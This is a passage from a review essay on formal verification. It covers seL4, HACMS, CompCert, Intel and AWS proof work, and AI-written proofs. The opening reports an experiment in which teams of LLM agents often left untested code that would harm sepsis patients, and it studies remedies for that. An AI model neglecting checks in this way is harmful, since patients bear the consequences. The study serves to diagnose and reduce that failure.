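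Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

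The adjustment does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news task, the same explanation worked consistently only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic.

The results for the remedies are firmer, because Srinivasan and colleagues set these up themselves. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the project manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious within their own modules,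 since they tested the complete program no more often. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy across both tasks.

In Gaia's terms, the safety lead is a role and the specification is a set of organisational rules. But Srinivasan and colleagues drew their explanation from psychological studies of bystanders and research on the *Challenger* disaster, and mention the older agent literature only briefly. Their remedies also take far less work to apply than a methodology, because they are instructions in English. Their test harness, magelab, covers part of what Prometheus covers, but more directly. It runs a single file that lists the agents, their roles and tools, and who can message whom, so nobody has to translate a diagram into code.

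### Permission rules

Agent researchers have long studied norms, which state what an agent must do, may do or must not do. But the rules about what deployed LLM agents may do come mostly from ordinary web security. Under the A2A specification, a server must refuse requests without valid credentials, return an error when the caller lacks permission, and list only the tasks that the caller may see. With suitable settings, a server would stop one ward's agent from cancelling another ward's delivery, however persuasive the agent's message.

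The Agentic AI Foundation reports that calls and messages through WeChat's integration require dual authorisation, and that Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping agents with a separate protocol for authorising payments. It gives no figures for how many requests these authorisation checks handle or block. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in presenting A2A well.

These rules are only partly formal. A2A has a machine-readable definition of its data formats, but its permission rules are English sentences that each company implements in its own code. Companies can instead write permissions in a language with precise semantics, as Amazon's verified authorisation engine shows. Nobody seems to have published how many deployed agents use such rules.

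The great advantage of a check outside the model over tools such as AJPF is that nobody has to predict what the model will do. If the building's control system keeps a closed corridor locked, the robot stays out whatever the model decides. But permissions cannot make an agent do something it has neglected. The coders in the sepsis experiment could all run the complete program, and no permission rule would have stopped them from leaving that to someone else.

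### Why demand did not revive the older tools

A shortage of demand cannot have been the main reason why companies ignored agent languages and methodologies. Demand arrived, and developers built new frameworks.

The technical explanation fits better. Logan argued that BDI languages left the difficult decisions to the programmer. Language models can make many of those decisions, if unreliably, and companies began to deploy agents soon after that became possible. The history of the standards fits too. FIPA's standard came before there were many agents worth connecting, while A2A came once there were, and the largest cloud providers supported it within a year.

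The work of building traditional agents also played a part, because somebody had to write every plan and define every term. Dignum and Dignum note that calls to a commercial model can cost a few hundred dollars a month, while a traditional agent costs almost nothing to run. Companies pay for the models anyway, which suggests that they care less about running costs than about what an agent can do and how much work it takes to build.

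A cultural barrier between machine learning and agent research seems to explain the missing citations better than it explains why the earlier tools went unused. If the main obstacle were that machine learning researchers didn't know about the tools, agent researchers, who did, should have been quick to combine them with language models. They have done little of that, though this is not conclusive because they are a small community with limited resources.

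Companies have deployed LLM agents that are harder to verify than any BDI program, which also weakens Winikoff's view that a lack of assurance held agents back. But most of the deployments the Agentic AI Foundation names are in phones, shopping and business software, where a mistake seldom kills anyone, so they are weaker evidence about what buyers of hospital robots or pilotless aircraft would accept.

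## The seL4 operating system kernel: what a full proof of software costs

A permission check outside an AI model is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Suppose the hospital robot's camera program and motor controls share one computer. If an attacker takes over the camera program, the kernel has to stop it from controlling the motors. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, so a single error in it can defeat every other protection.

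seL4 is a kernel small enough to prove correct. Its developers, at the Australian research organisation NICTA and the University of New South Wales, left device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs outside the kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification says. They also recorded what the work cost.

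### What the team proved

The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They then proved that the C code refines it, meaning that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The proof relies on a relation R that says when a state of the specification, σ, matches a state of the code, s. For every step the code can take, the team had to show that

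if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

If the code and the specification start in matching states and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again.

Suppose the specification contains a list of programs waiting to run, and the code stores this list as a chain of records, each with pointers to the next and previous records. The states match if the chain contains the same programs in the same order. To remove a program from the middle, the code changes two pointers, and the team has to show that the new chain matches the shorter list.

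That argument works only if the chain was intact to begin with. A property like this is called an invariant because it has to hold before and after every call to the kernel. Invariants take a lot of work because the team has to prove that nothing else in the kernel breaks them, including code unrelated to waiting programs. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. They worked in two stages, first from the abstract specification to a detailed design and then from the design to the C code. Invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in the first stage.

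The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer, even if the programs running on it are malicious. But in 2009 this depended on the team's assumption that the compiler, the hardware, the cache management and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The team also left the code that starts the kernel out of the proof. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

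The team later removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The team also proved that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot change or learn data that the access rules withhold from it. The secrecy proof does not cover timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

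Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can be wrong. In the hospital example, seL4 could guarantee that the camera program never writes to the motor controls if the designer set up the access rules correctly, but not that the motor program stays out of a closed corridor.

### Twenty person-years

The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years, including the proof, which is twice the estimate for writing seL4 conventionally.

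In 2014 Klein and colleagues put seL4's total cost at $362 per line of code. They compared this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at EAL6, the second-highest level of an international security standard, which requires less proof than seL4 provides. Their 2009 paper had given the EAL6 figure as $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo. The correction cuts seL4's apparent advantage from nearly 28-fold to less than threefold. The comparison also sets one project's own accounts against an industry rule of thumb, so it shows only that the proof was affordable by the standards of a very expensive market.

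The proof did reduce the number of errors in the kernel. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The kernel had not been through a commercial test programme, though, which would probably have found more than 16 defects.

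Later changes to the kernel required repairing the proof, and the effort depended more on how many invariants a change affected than on its size.

| Change | Size of the change | Time to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day of programming | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day to design and program | Less than a week |
| Redesigned scheduler | Small edits in many places | 9 person-months |
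| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |

A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something. A reply capability lets a program answer one message, after which the kernel deletes the capability. The kernel had previously allowed capabilities to be created and deleted only under restricted conditions. With reply capabilities, both happened during ordinary messages, when some of the conditions that the old proof needed were false. The team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

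### A second measurement: CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. It has about 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Donaldson breaks these down into about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for defining the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. That is just over five lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with about 19 for seL4, excluding tools and libraries.

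Part of the difference probably comes from the programming language. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C, where any piece of code may alter memory that another piece depends on. Neither ratio is a safe guide to larger programs. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof.

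Outsiders also tested how well CompCert's proof prevented bugs. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors, had found hundreds of bugs in the popular compilers GCC and LLVM. According to a report by its developers, quoted on the seL4 project's page about its proofs, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding a case in which CompCert's early 2011 development version produced wrong code. It found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

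### Attacking a helicopter

The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for a more dramatic test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The aircraft part of the programme cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. In 2013 a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

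*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by the seL4 team, explains how engineers then rebuilt the computer that managed the helicopter's missions. They first ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate parts that could communicate only through narrow channels. They rewrote the critical parts, such as the one that checks commands from the ground, to run directly on seL4. The camera software, which they expected to have weaknesses, stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.

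DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team spent six weeks attacking the new system without success. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's partition, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the programme repeated the attack in flight. DARPA says the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

This is strong evidence that the rebuilt system was secure, since the attackers had the source code and documentation and a red team had easily beaten the old version. It is weaker evidence that the proofs made it secure, because the engineers had also isolated the camera, rewritten the critical code and added a component to authenticate commands. Nobody attacked a version with the same design but an unverified kernel, and that version might have withstood six weeks of attack too.

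Much of the software on board had no full proof of correctness. DARPA says researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on an earlier test vehicle, a small quadcopter, "with formal methods", but that phrase covers very different guarantees. On the helicopter, engineers wrote several critical components in Ivory, a language that rules out certain crashes and memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does its job. Kathleen Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* lists some properties that researchers did prove for the whole system, including that the vehicle acts on authenticated messages it receives. The seL4 team say the link between their theorems and the overall security analysis remained informal.

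### After HACMS

DARPA later applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and says they have reached parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries. The seL4 team reported in 2018 that aerospace companies and others were using the kernel, and that CompCert had become a commercial product. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme later relied on HACMS as a precedent.

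But the defence industry as a whole did not follow. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that until recently complexity had kept formally verified software from wide adoption there, and urges rapid action. It gives no count of deployed systems. DARPA has also started PROVERS, a programme to help engineers without specialist training design software that is easier to verify and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. This suggests that HACMS did not solve those problems.

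In an early result from PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its unmodified drone mission software in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission. This matched only the first step of the helicopter's conversion, eight years after the helicopter flew. Collins describes the work as a basis for later phases that will make more use of formal methods.

### Four problems of scale

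Donaldson attributes the limited impact of formal methods almost entirely to four problems of scale, described as they stood before AI could help with proofs.

seL4 illustrates how long software proofs can be. A proof is also hard to schedule, because the people writing it never know how close they are to finishing. A small flaw in a definition can turn out to make the main theorem false.

Automatic tools avoid most of that writing but run into algorithmic limits, such as state explosion. With tools that rely on a solver, renaming a variable or reordering some statements can also break a proof that worked before. The programmer gets little indication of what to change.

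Building tools for real software also takes work, because researchers often develop a method for a small, tidy language, while companies have macros, assembly code, old libraries and complicated build systems. Coverity's developers, who made a commercial program for finding bugs, had to handle many dialects of C before they could analyse their customers' code.

Finally, a company needs a team that has mastered the method and can divide the work. Members of the seL4 project wrote that the interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable", although they found a structure that let them share the work.

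The problems grouped here as "scale" differ in ways that affect what might fix them. Long proofs are mainly an economic barrier, since the seL4 team showed that people can write them if somebody pays. State explosion is a technical barrier, and a bigger budget only postpones it. The shortage of tools and trained people is partly cultural, because universities decide what to teach and which work earns a promotion.

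### From proofs to random tests

Donaldson had tried to avoid these problems with GPUVerify, his tool for proving that graphics-processor programs contain no data races. It relied on facts about each program's loops that were too intricate to expect programmers to supply, so the tool generated many candidates and discarded those it could not prove. Verification was automatic when the candidates were good, but otherwise the user got a warning that looked just like a report of a real bug. Switching solvers could also greatly change how long a proof took.

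People at Donaldson's talks kept asking whether they could trust the compiler that translates a verified program for the graphics processor. A colleague suggested looking for compiler bugs by random testing, or fuzzing, as the tool Csmith does. Donaldson recruited an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, who built a version of it for OpenCL, a language for graphics processors. It found more than 50 compiler bugs, mostly in commercial products, with no false alarms.

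His group next tested compilers for shaders, the programs that draw images on a screen. Graphics standards deliberately allow small differences in arithmetic between devices, so there is no single correct image to compare with. The group's tool, GraphicsFuzz, changed a shader in ways that should not affect the image, such as adding code that never runs, and checked whether the same device still drew much the same image. It found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver the group tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs.

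Google bought the resulting company in 2018 and used the technique to add tests to the official suite for Vulkan, a graphics standard. Drivers have to pass that suite to count as conforming, so the work now affects manufacturers who have never used the tool.

GPUVerify and the fuzzers did different jobs. GPUVerify looked for races in programs, whereas the fuzzers looked for errors in compilers, where a standard that allows many correct images gives a verifier little to prove. But the two methods did compete for the time of researchers and developers. Fuzzing worked on very large software straight away and found bugs that manufacturers fixed, which was enough for them to adopt it. It doesn't guarantee that the last bug is gone, but Donaldson's experience suggests that many developers can do without that guarantee if they get useful results quickly.

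### Whether cost explains the low adoption

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says formal methods are rarely used because, for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Yet he says that even engineers of medical devices and aircraft, where bugs can be very expensive, seldom use formal methods. He suggests that this is partly because users, rather than developers, bear the cost of bugs, and partly because proofs would be too expensive for most developers even if they did bear that cost.

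seL4 allows a sharper test, because its team has already paid for the proof and published it with the code. A company that adopts the kernel unchanged doesn't have to prove anything about it. If the price of proof were the only obstacle, seL4 should have spread through the defence industry once it was available. But the adopter still has to divide existing software into partitions, rewrite the critical parts and keep to a version of the kernel that the proof covers. For systems that already exist, this re-engineering may deter companies more than the price of the proof.

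An older explanation comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). The paper argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, restate it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the proof of a program because it would be long, shallow and dull. In its imagined example, a programmer submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and has to accept the result on blind faith.

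De Millo and colleagues were right about the proof's length and likely readership. Printed out, the seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 pages. But people can have grounds for trusting it without reading it, because a small, simple program can check every step. They need to read only the specification and the assumptions, which are much shorter and which experts can debate in the usual way. De Millo and colleagues also thought it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real task, and seL4 has refuted that.

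The paper may still have influenced people who made decisions about software. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he had learned from it why he should not look for proofs that his programs were correct. We can't tell from one letter how many others drew the same conclusion. In another *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport complained that the paper offered a false choice between ignoring verification and a hopelessly naive version of it.

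De Millo and colleagues' argument about change held up better. They wrote that real programs need constant modification, and that there was no reason to think verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. This was too pessimistic for seL4, where even adding reply capabilities took only 17 percent of the original proof effort. But that change affected less than 5 percent of the code, and the team had to be ready to do such work for as long as it developed the kernel. This is also an economic barrier, and it recurs with each new feature.

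It also helps explain which programs have proofs. A C compiler has a published language standard to meet, and a kernel offers a small set of services, but the hospital's rules for allocating jobs to robots might change every month. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that more than half the code in production systems consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered impossible to verify. The HACMS engineers accepted that much of their code would remain unverified, and used seL4 to limit the damage that code could do.

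### Training

Many practitioners blame a shortage of skills. Hall's *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* dismissed the idea that formal methods require highly trained mathematicians, arguing that any engineer can learn the mathematics needed for specifications. In Donaldson's experience, specifications are harder to write than Hall claimed, and many methods also require proofs.

Gleirscher's *Formal Methods* (2018) is an early report on the survey he later published with Marmsoler. Respondents intended to use formal methods more and considered them useful, but did not find them easy to use. The main challenges included scalability, skills and education. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 leading specialists, including three Turing Award winners. Formal Methods Europe's *New survey papers on formal methods* (2020) calls the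 two surveys complementary, but both are biased towards people who already know the methods.

DARPA also lists a steep learning curve, a shortage of trained users and unpolished tools among the drawbacks of formal methods. Yet Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding of the helicopter. They used a kernel that others had verified, and tools that generated some of the connecting code together with its proofs. Lack of training seems to be a much smaller obstacle for engineers who build on verified components than for those who write the proofs.

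## Processor design and Amazon Web Services: where formal methods became routine

Intel and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, employ people to write specifications and proofs as part of ordinary product development. High stakes alone cannot explain this because, as Kleppmann points out, even aircraft and medical device engineers seldom use formal methods.

### The Pentium division bug

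Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a faster method of division. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division bug to the pattern of transistors on the chip. It explains that the older Intel 486 worked out one bit of the answer at a time, while the Pentium worked out two. At each step, the Pentium looked up the next digit in a table, using rounded values of the divisor and the remainder. The digit could be slightly wrong because the method allowed negative digits that corrected earlier ones. In decimal, somebody dividing 870 by 30 might guess 3 as the tens digit. That leaves 870 − 900 = −30, so the next digit is −1 and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29.

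Later digits can correct only a small error. The Pentium worked in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, every step has to satisfy

|p/d − q| ≤ 2/3

The chip multiplies what is left by four before the next step, so p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose p/d is 2.6. If the table gives 2, the remaining 0.6 becomes 2.4. If the table gives 0, the whole 2.6 remains and becomes 10.4, and no later digit can bring it back into range.

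Five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. Intel said a script had dropped them, but the chip's transistors suggest a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, which left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless. In that case, a check that the chip contained the table as defined would have passed, and only a check against the inequality, or against division itself, would have exposed the error.

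Intel's own tests revealed the problem in May 1994. Only about one in 9 billion values triggered it, so the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed wrong results and wrote to computer magazines after Intel's technical support brushed him off. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. It dropped that condition in December, after weeks of ridicule and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers. Replacing the chips cost $475 million. Users usually bear the cost of bugs, as Kleppmann points out, and they nearly did here, until bad publicity shifted the cost to Intel.

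### How proof replaced testing in one part of the processor

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), of Intel, say that the company has focused on formal verification of arithmetic ever since. The change still took more than a decade. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) describes the first concerted effort, on the Pentium Pro, as essentially a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, Intel moved the work into its product development organisation. The work found more than 100 logic errors in that design. Intel's validation staff believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. Random inputs would have triggered one of these, a multiplication error, about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts.

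For the Core i7, launched in 2008, Intel made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out computations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks a program's instructions. For each one, the team proved a statement of the form

constraints → (result = spec(inputs))

This means the result always matches the specification as long as the surrounding circuits obey certain constraints. Testing cannot establish this, because a single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input combinations.

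The team used symbolic simulation, which feeds variables instead of zeros and ones into a simulated circuit. For a circuit that adds two single bits, *a* and *b*, the simulation returns "*a* or *b* but not both" for the sum and "*a* and *b*" for the carry. One run covers all four cases, and the computer then compares the formulas with the specification. Most microinstructions needed little more than this. The formulas for multiplication and division grow too large, so people had to split the proof into stages. The control logic also needed a handwritten invariant with about 800 parts.

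The project took about 20 person-years, roughly as much as the seL4 proof. Its team of five to eight was perhaps slightly larger than a testing team for the same component would have been. Three errors reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than for any other cluster, and tests of the whole chip design caught two more that the proofs had missed. Of these five errors, three came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs the team had not finished in time. The comparison between clusters is only suggestive, since some are harder to design than others.

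Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had previously looked like a poor investment. When engineers add it to a full programme of tests, the tests find most of the errors, so a small amount of proof finds nothing new and a thorough effort finds only a few obscure errors. Proof compared well with testing on the Core i7 because it replaced most of the cluster's tests.

Intel still relied on simulation for most of the rest of the processor, including the parts that fetch instructions, schedule them and access memory. Simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished product, so all the simulation before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real use. The team also used whole-chip simulation to automatically check the assumptions about surrounding circuits behind its proofs, and had to refine many of them.

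*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. The paper also describes how Intel's engineers put the tools to a new use after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities that let programs read secret data. The engineers searched the execution cluster for similar leaks and found potential ones that were previously unknown. Proving that every result is correct does not rule out such leaks, because the proof covers only the results.

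### Why arithmetic circuits suit proof

An arithmetic circuit has a fixed number of bits, so verifying it avoids the undecidability that limits the analysis of programs with unbounded memory. Its specification also changes slowly, because a public standard, IEEE 754, defines the results of basic floating-point arithmetic and each new processor has to run old programs. Intel can therefore reuse much of its specification and proof code. Writing the specifications still took a lot of work, because many internal operations lacked precise documentation and the team often struggled to determine which outputs did not matter.

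Manufacturers also cannot rewire a chip after they have sold it, so they need to correct design errors before then. Intel normally spends another 9 to 12 months correcting a new design after sending it to the factory. Once a chip is sold, software can sometimes avoid a faulty circuit, as it did for Pentium division, but this usually makes programs run more slowly.

Formal verification is less common outside arithmetic. *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024) cites a survey in which 30 to 35 percent of chip designs used it. About half of this use came from ready-made checks for common faults, which need little expertise. Engineers have to write their own properties to check anything more specific.

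### From design models to proofs at Amazon

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that AWS engineers had used formal specification and model checking since 2011 to solve difficult design problems in critical systems. The engineers wrote their specifications in Lamport's language TLA+ and aimed to find subtle design errors before building anything.

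Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019 AWS has therefore developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as several state machines that exchange messages, which is close to how AWS programmers already think of their services. The hospital's control desk and each of its robots would be separate state machines.

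AWS's storage service, S3, used to be "eventually consistent", so a customer who saved a file and immediately read it back might get the old version. To change this, the team redesigned the protocol for S3's index of stored data and used P to remove several errors from the design before release.

Brooker and Desai count a wide range of techniques as formal or semi-formal, including some that most people would call testing.

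| Technique | Where AWS used it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with P | S3's change to strong consistency | Several design errors removed early |
| Modelling with P and TLA+ | How the Aurora database commits transactions | 1.5 network round trips instead of 2 |
| Random tests against a written specification | ShardStore, which stores S3's data on disk | Faster development, but no figure |
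| Proof of selected properties with Kani | Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines | Key properties hold whatever a customer's program does |
| Proof in HOL Light, a proof assistant | Faster RSA encryption on Amazon's Graviton 2 chip | Up to 94 percent more throughput |

The performance gains help explain why these methods lasted. An engineer who can check a risky optimisation is more willing to try it, and AWS saves money each time the faster code runs. However, Brooker and Desai work at AWS and chose successful examples. They describe the returns as excellent without giving overall costs or the share of teams that use each technique. They reserve full proof for cases that justify the investment, such as security boundaries.

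Even where formal methods are routine, engineers still rely heavily on testing. Cedar, a language AWS released in 2023 for writing access rules, has a formal model with proofs and a separate production version written in Rust. Engineers run both on random inputs and compare the answers. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports that these comparisons had found 25 bugs and failed proofs had found four. Finding those 25 also depended on the formal work, since the model supplied the right answers for the comparisons.

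### Rebuilding the authorization engine

AWS has a second, older system for access rules. It decides whether to allow each request to more than 200 AWS services, and it runs over a billion times a second. After about a decade, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change was safe. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe spending four years replacing it with a verified version that behaves the same way.

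The old engine was written in Java, and the available verifiers did not handle some of the Java features it used well. So the team wrote the new one in Dafny, whose solver searches for proofs automatically. They also built a compiler that turns the Dafny code into readable Java, so that colleagues who did not know Dafny could review it. The implementation is 2,751 lines. The specification and proofs add 11,570 lines and descriptions of the Java libraries add 1,557, or nearly five lines of formal material for each line of implementation.

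Nobody had a complete specification of the old engine, so the team reconstructed one from its code and documentation. Random comparisons between an early version of this specification and the old engine exposed 13 differences, which the team corrected. They later proved 52 properties of the specification to check that it made sense, including that a rule denying access overrides any rule allowing it.

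In 2023 the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, with only the old engine's decisions taking effect. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by the specification. In one, the team had ignored milliseconds in dates and times because rule changes take seconds to spread through AWS, but the old engine's answers sometimes depended on them. The proofs could not have revealed this, because the code correctly implemented the wrong specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS launched it in 2024 without incident.

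The new engine is about three times as fast, partly because of the rewrite and partly because of later optimisations that the team proved correct. Nobody built an unverified replacement for comparison, so it is unclear how much the proofs contributed.

As the project grew, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even an unrelated one. Repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days. Chakarov and colleagues responded by running all proofs in one standard environment and blocking changes that made them much less stable. They also rewrote the most fragile proofs to hide definitions that the solver did not need. In the string-processing module, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4.

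The team gained stability by giving up some of the automation that makes Dafny attractive. Donaldson notes that AWS has named unstable proofs as an obstacle to wider use of Dafny. Chakarov and colleagues say they can now make changes swiftly, but they do not compare release times before and after the switch.

### The conditions for routine use

Railway signalling is a useful third case because regulators have more influence there. Paris's driverless metro Line 14 opened in 1998 with safety-critical software that Matra Transport developed using the B method. Engineers using this method begin with an abstract specification and prove that each more detailed version agrees with it, down to the code. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, "highly recommends" formal methods at its two highest safety levels, although developers may use other approved techniques.

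| Condition | Intel's arithmetic | AWS's authorization engine | Railway signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is costly and visible | Yes, as the 1994 recall showed | Yes, but no disaster prompted the work | Yes, trains can collide |
| The developer bears the cost | Only after public pressure | Yes, AWS runs the service itself | Partly, because a line cannot open without approval |
| The specification is stable | Public standard and old programs | Behaviour that customers already rely on | Long-standing rules, but a new track layout for each site |
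| Tools fit existing work | Nightly proofs alongside simulation | Readable Java and automatic checks on each change | Proofs count as evidence for approval |

The AWS column shows that a company can invest in proof without first suffering a disaster. AWS engineers acted because fear of breaking something was slowing them down. They used the old engine's behaviour as their specification, so a stable specification does not have to be written down.

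Railway regulation partly replaces the first two conditions. A supplier that needs approval before a line can open loses money if its evidence is inadequate, even if no train has ever crashed. But regulation is not enough by itself. Although aviation authorities also accept some formal analysis, it is still rarely used in aircraft. Signalling also has the advantage of short, old rules, such as never giving two trains conflicting routes.

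Intel and AWS also have in-house experts who can build or adapt the tools. Intel has its own verification framework, and AWS employs Dafny's creator, Rustan Leino, and supports the development of Lean and Kani. Few companies could afford this. Murphy expects chip companies without such experts to hire specialist firms for difficult proofs. Even at AWS, training and hard-to-use tools are among the barriers Brooker and Desai list, and they hope AI assistants will help engineers write specifications.

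Scale matters too. Intel can spread 20 person-years of work over all the processors it sells, and AWS can spread four years of work over a billion decisions a second. A hospital with six robots could meet every condition in the table and still find a proof too expensive, unless it shared the cost with other hospitals.

### Verified parts of unverified systems

These are small components of much larger systems that nobody has verified. The authorization engine has fewer than 3,000 lines of implementation, and Intel's execution cluster is one of several in each core. In one of the three errors that escaped from the cluster, the cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory system, but the protocol itself led to the wrong kind of error report, a mistake that no proof about the cluster alone could have found.

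At AWS too, software that works as designed can produce bad results. Brooker and Desai describe metastable failures, in which a brief overload leaves a system stuck even after the load returns to normal. Programs that time out and retry their requests can keep the system overloaded, although each one does what its designers intended. AWS increasingly uses simulation to study such failures. Similarly, a correct authorization engine enforces a customer's access rules even if they are badly chosen. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues therefore built a tool to analyse how several types of access rule interact (*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, 2025).

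Chip industry surveys also suggest that formally verifying parts of a design has not made whole designs reliable. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips got a design right at the first manufacture, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens, which sells verification tools, names no single cause but suggests that risk increasingly comes from interactions between hardware, software and other parts of a system. The results do not show that formal verification failed, because designs also became more complex and might have done worse without it.

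The component proofs are valuable despite this objection, because Intel and AWS chose parts that other parts rely on and whose correct behaviour they could define independently of the rest of the system. A division circuit, for example, has to divide correctly whichever program uses it. But the proofs give little evidence that the same methods would work for a whole processor or cloud service, where much of the difficulty is deciding what correct behaviour is.

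## Proofs written by AI: which costs fall and which remain

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that language models will make proofs much cheaper, because within a few years they will write them without expert guidance. He also argued that AI-written code needs checking, and he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If a model invents a false proof, he reasoned, it does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He suspected that the main obstacle would soon be cultural, since people would have to realise that the methods had become practical.

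He accepted that somebody would still have to decide what to prove, but thought that deciding was much quicker than writing a proof by hand. Research from 2026 supports most of what he wrote about proofs, but suggests that he underestimated how hard it is to get a specification right.

### What a proof checker rejects

The claim about proof checkers is the easiest to defend. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey describes directing a small group of AI agents for five weeks without reviewing any of their proofs. In two of those weeks, the checker and the agents' reviews of each other's work caught about 250 errors, such as claims that the measurements didn't fully support. No incorrect proof entered the record.

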